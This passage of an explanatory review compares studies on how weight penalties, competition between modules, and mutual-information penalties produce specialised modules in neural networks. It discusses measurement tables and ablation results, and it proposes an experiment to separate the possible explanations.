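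An L2 penalty had a much weaker effect, probably because it hardly discourages small weights. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces an L1 penalty by as much as shrinking one from 1.02 to 1.01, but for an L2 penalty the first reduction is nearly 70 times smaller than the second. Weak connections that slightly affect every rule can therefore remain under an L2 penalty, while an L1 penalty pushes them to zero.

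At strength 5, a subnetwork made of only the weights selected for one rule kept almost all of the full network's accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others, though the gap was not always large. In some networks, the researchers gave one rule five times its usual importance during training. In the networks with the clearest specialisation, a subnetwork's relative accuracy was 0.16 to 0.19 higher on its own rule than its average on the other four. Accuracy is measured per binary digit, so guessing gets about half of them right, which limits how large the gap can be.

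In a further test, the researchers calculated a(a + b) by feeding the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork, without any retraining. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, this matched or beat the full network's accuracy on that rule. It also worked without a penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. This is good evidence that the subnetworks perform addition and multiplication, though the researchers chose how to connect them.

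These results show that pressure on the weights can produce specialisation. But the researchers did not test whether the subnetworks' weights formed clusters, so a plot of the same networks' weights might show no clusters.

### Modules that compete for images

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 units into four modules and let only the most active module respond to each image. They added two terms to the training error, one that makes the choice of module more decisive and one that spreads the images evenly over the modules. Neither term uses the image's class, although the ordinary training error does.

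They trained these networks on photographs from 100 classes and compared them with ordinary networks and with networks trained by Golechha and colleagues' method. They measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. This is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It would be 0 if the two were unrelated, and 1.39 if the class always determined the module and each of the four modules was the most active for the same number of images.

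| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

By this measure, clustering the weights produced almost no specialisation, while competition produced clear specialisation. Related classes, such as different dog breeds, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. However, the measure is close to what the competition rewards, since both favour decisive choices of module that are spread evenly across the modules.

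Ablation gave a different result. The researchers assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often. They then removed one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that module's classes with the drop on other classes.

| Layer | Training | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
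| Second | Clustered weights | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 21.9 points |
| Second | Competition | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Third | Clustered weights | 24.5 points | 10.6 points | 13.9 points |
| Third | Competition | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.1 points |

In the second layer, clustered weights had by far the largest gap, and competition did no better than ordinary training. Competition had the largest gap only in the third layer.

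The clustered networks' gaps may be misleading, because a few of their modules owned most of the classes. Suppose one module owns 90 classes and removing it causes a 40-point drop on every class, while another owns ten and removing it causes a 5-point drop on every class. Neither module is specialised, but the average drop across classes is 36.5 points for own classes and 8.5 for others, a gap of 28. The competing modules owned almost equal numbers of classes, so their gaps can't arise this way.

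### Two halves that share little information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided a recurrent network's units into two halves and penalised the mutual information between the two halves' activity during training. Because mutual information is hard to calculate directly, a second network learned to estimate it while the main network learned to reduce it.

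One task was to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. If both halves stored both bits, they would share a lot of information and be penalised for it. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is for each half to store one bit.

The networks learned the task in all 20 runs, with or without the penalty. The researchers measured specialisation by comparing how strongly each half's activity correlated with the two outputs, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The average score was 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it. The standard deviation with the penalty was 0.316, so the halves separated much less in some runs than in others. Correlations don't show what fails when one half is removed.

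During training, the activity of the two halves separated before their connections did. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the change in structure. The timing fits that idea, but the penalty acted directly on activity, so the order might differ in networks whose training penalises connections.

### Why the results differ

The kind of training pressure probably explains much of the difference. A network can have perfectly separate modules without any specialisation if each module learns to recognise every class and the output adds up their votes. Its clusterability would already be 1, so a reward for clustered weights would not push it to specialise. The mutual-information penalty would, because modules that encode the same information have high mutual information. Competition also discourages duplicate modules, since each module learns only from the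 images it responds to.

L1 penalties discourage copies but don't prevent them. Scarce connections and small modules had a similar effect in Béna and Goodman's networks. Sharma and colleagues doubt that penalising single weights works best, because a few strong connections can still carry signals throughout the network. In their recurrent networks, penalising multi-step paths gave lower errors than an L1 penalty, and the best L1 network had the weakest penalty they tried. They measured errors and paths, but not specialisation. An L1 penalty may work better in a network with few layers and separate outputs, where removing one connection near the output can remove a whole route to a rule.

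The tasks also differ in how much their parts have in common. Two memory bits are independent, and a² and b² each need only one of the two inputs. Photographs of deer and horses share edges, textures and shapes, so separate modules for them would have to learn many of the same features twice. The best evidence that this overlap matters comes from Béna and Goodman, who changed how closely the inputs were related while keeping the rest of the design the same.

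Depth may also contribute. With the L1 penalty, the deepest layer specialised most, and Rossigneux and Haroun found a similar trend in single training runs. Competition in the first fully connected layer gave a mutual information of 0.41 and lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, while competition in the third gave 0.66 and raised accuracy slightly. Early layers compute features that many tasks need. Units near the output can also look specialised because each output belongs to one rule or class. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Golechha and colleagues also imposed modules on a late layer of their image classifier.

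The studies also measured different things: the effects of single weights, the information in a module's activity, its correlation with the outputs, or the accuracy lost without it. The reversal in Rossigneux and Haroun's second layer shows that the measure used can change which training method appears to work.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same design on the same tasks with each kind of pressure, then running the same removal tests on every network. Equal blocks of units in an ordinary network would serve as a comparison. The experiment could also vary how much the tasks have in common and which layer is under pressure. Plotting each network's weights would show whether the networks that specialise are the ones whose dots form clusters.
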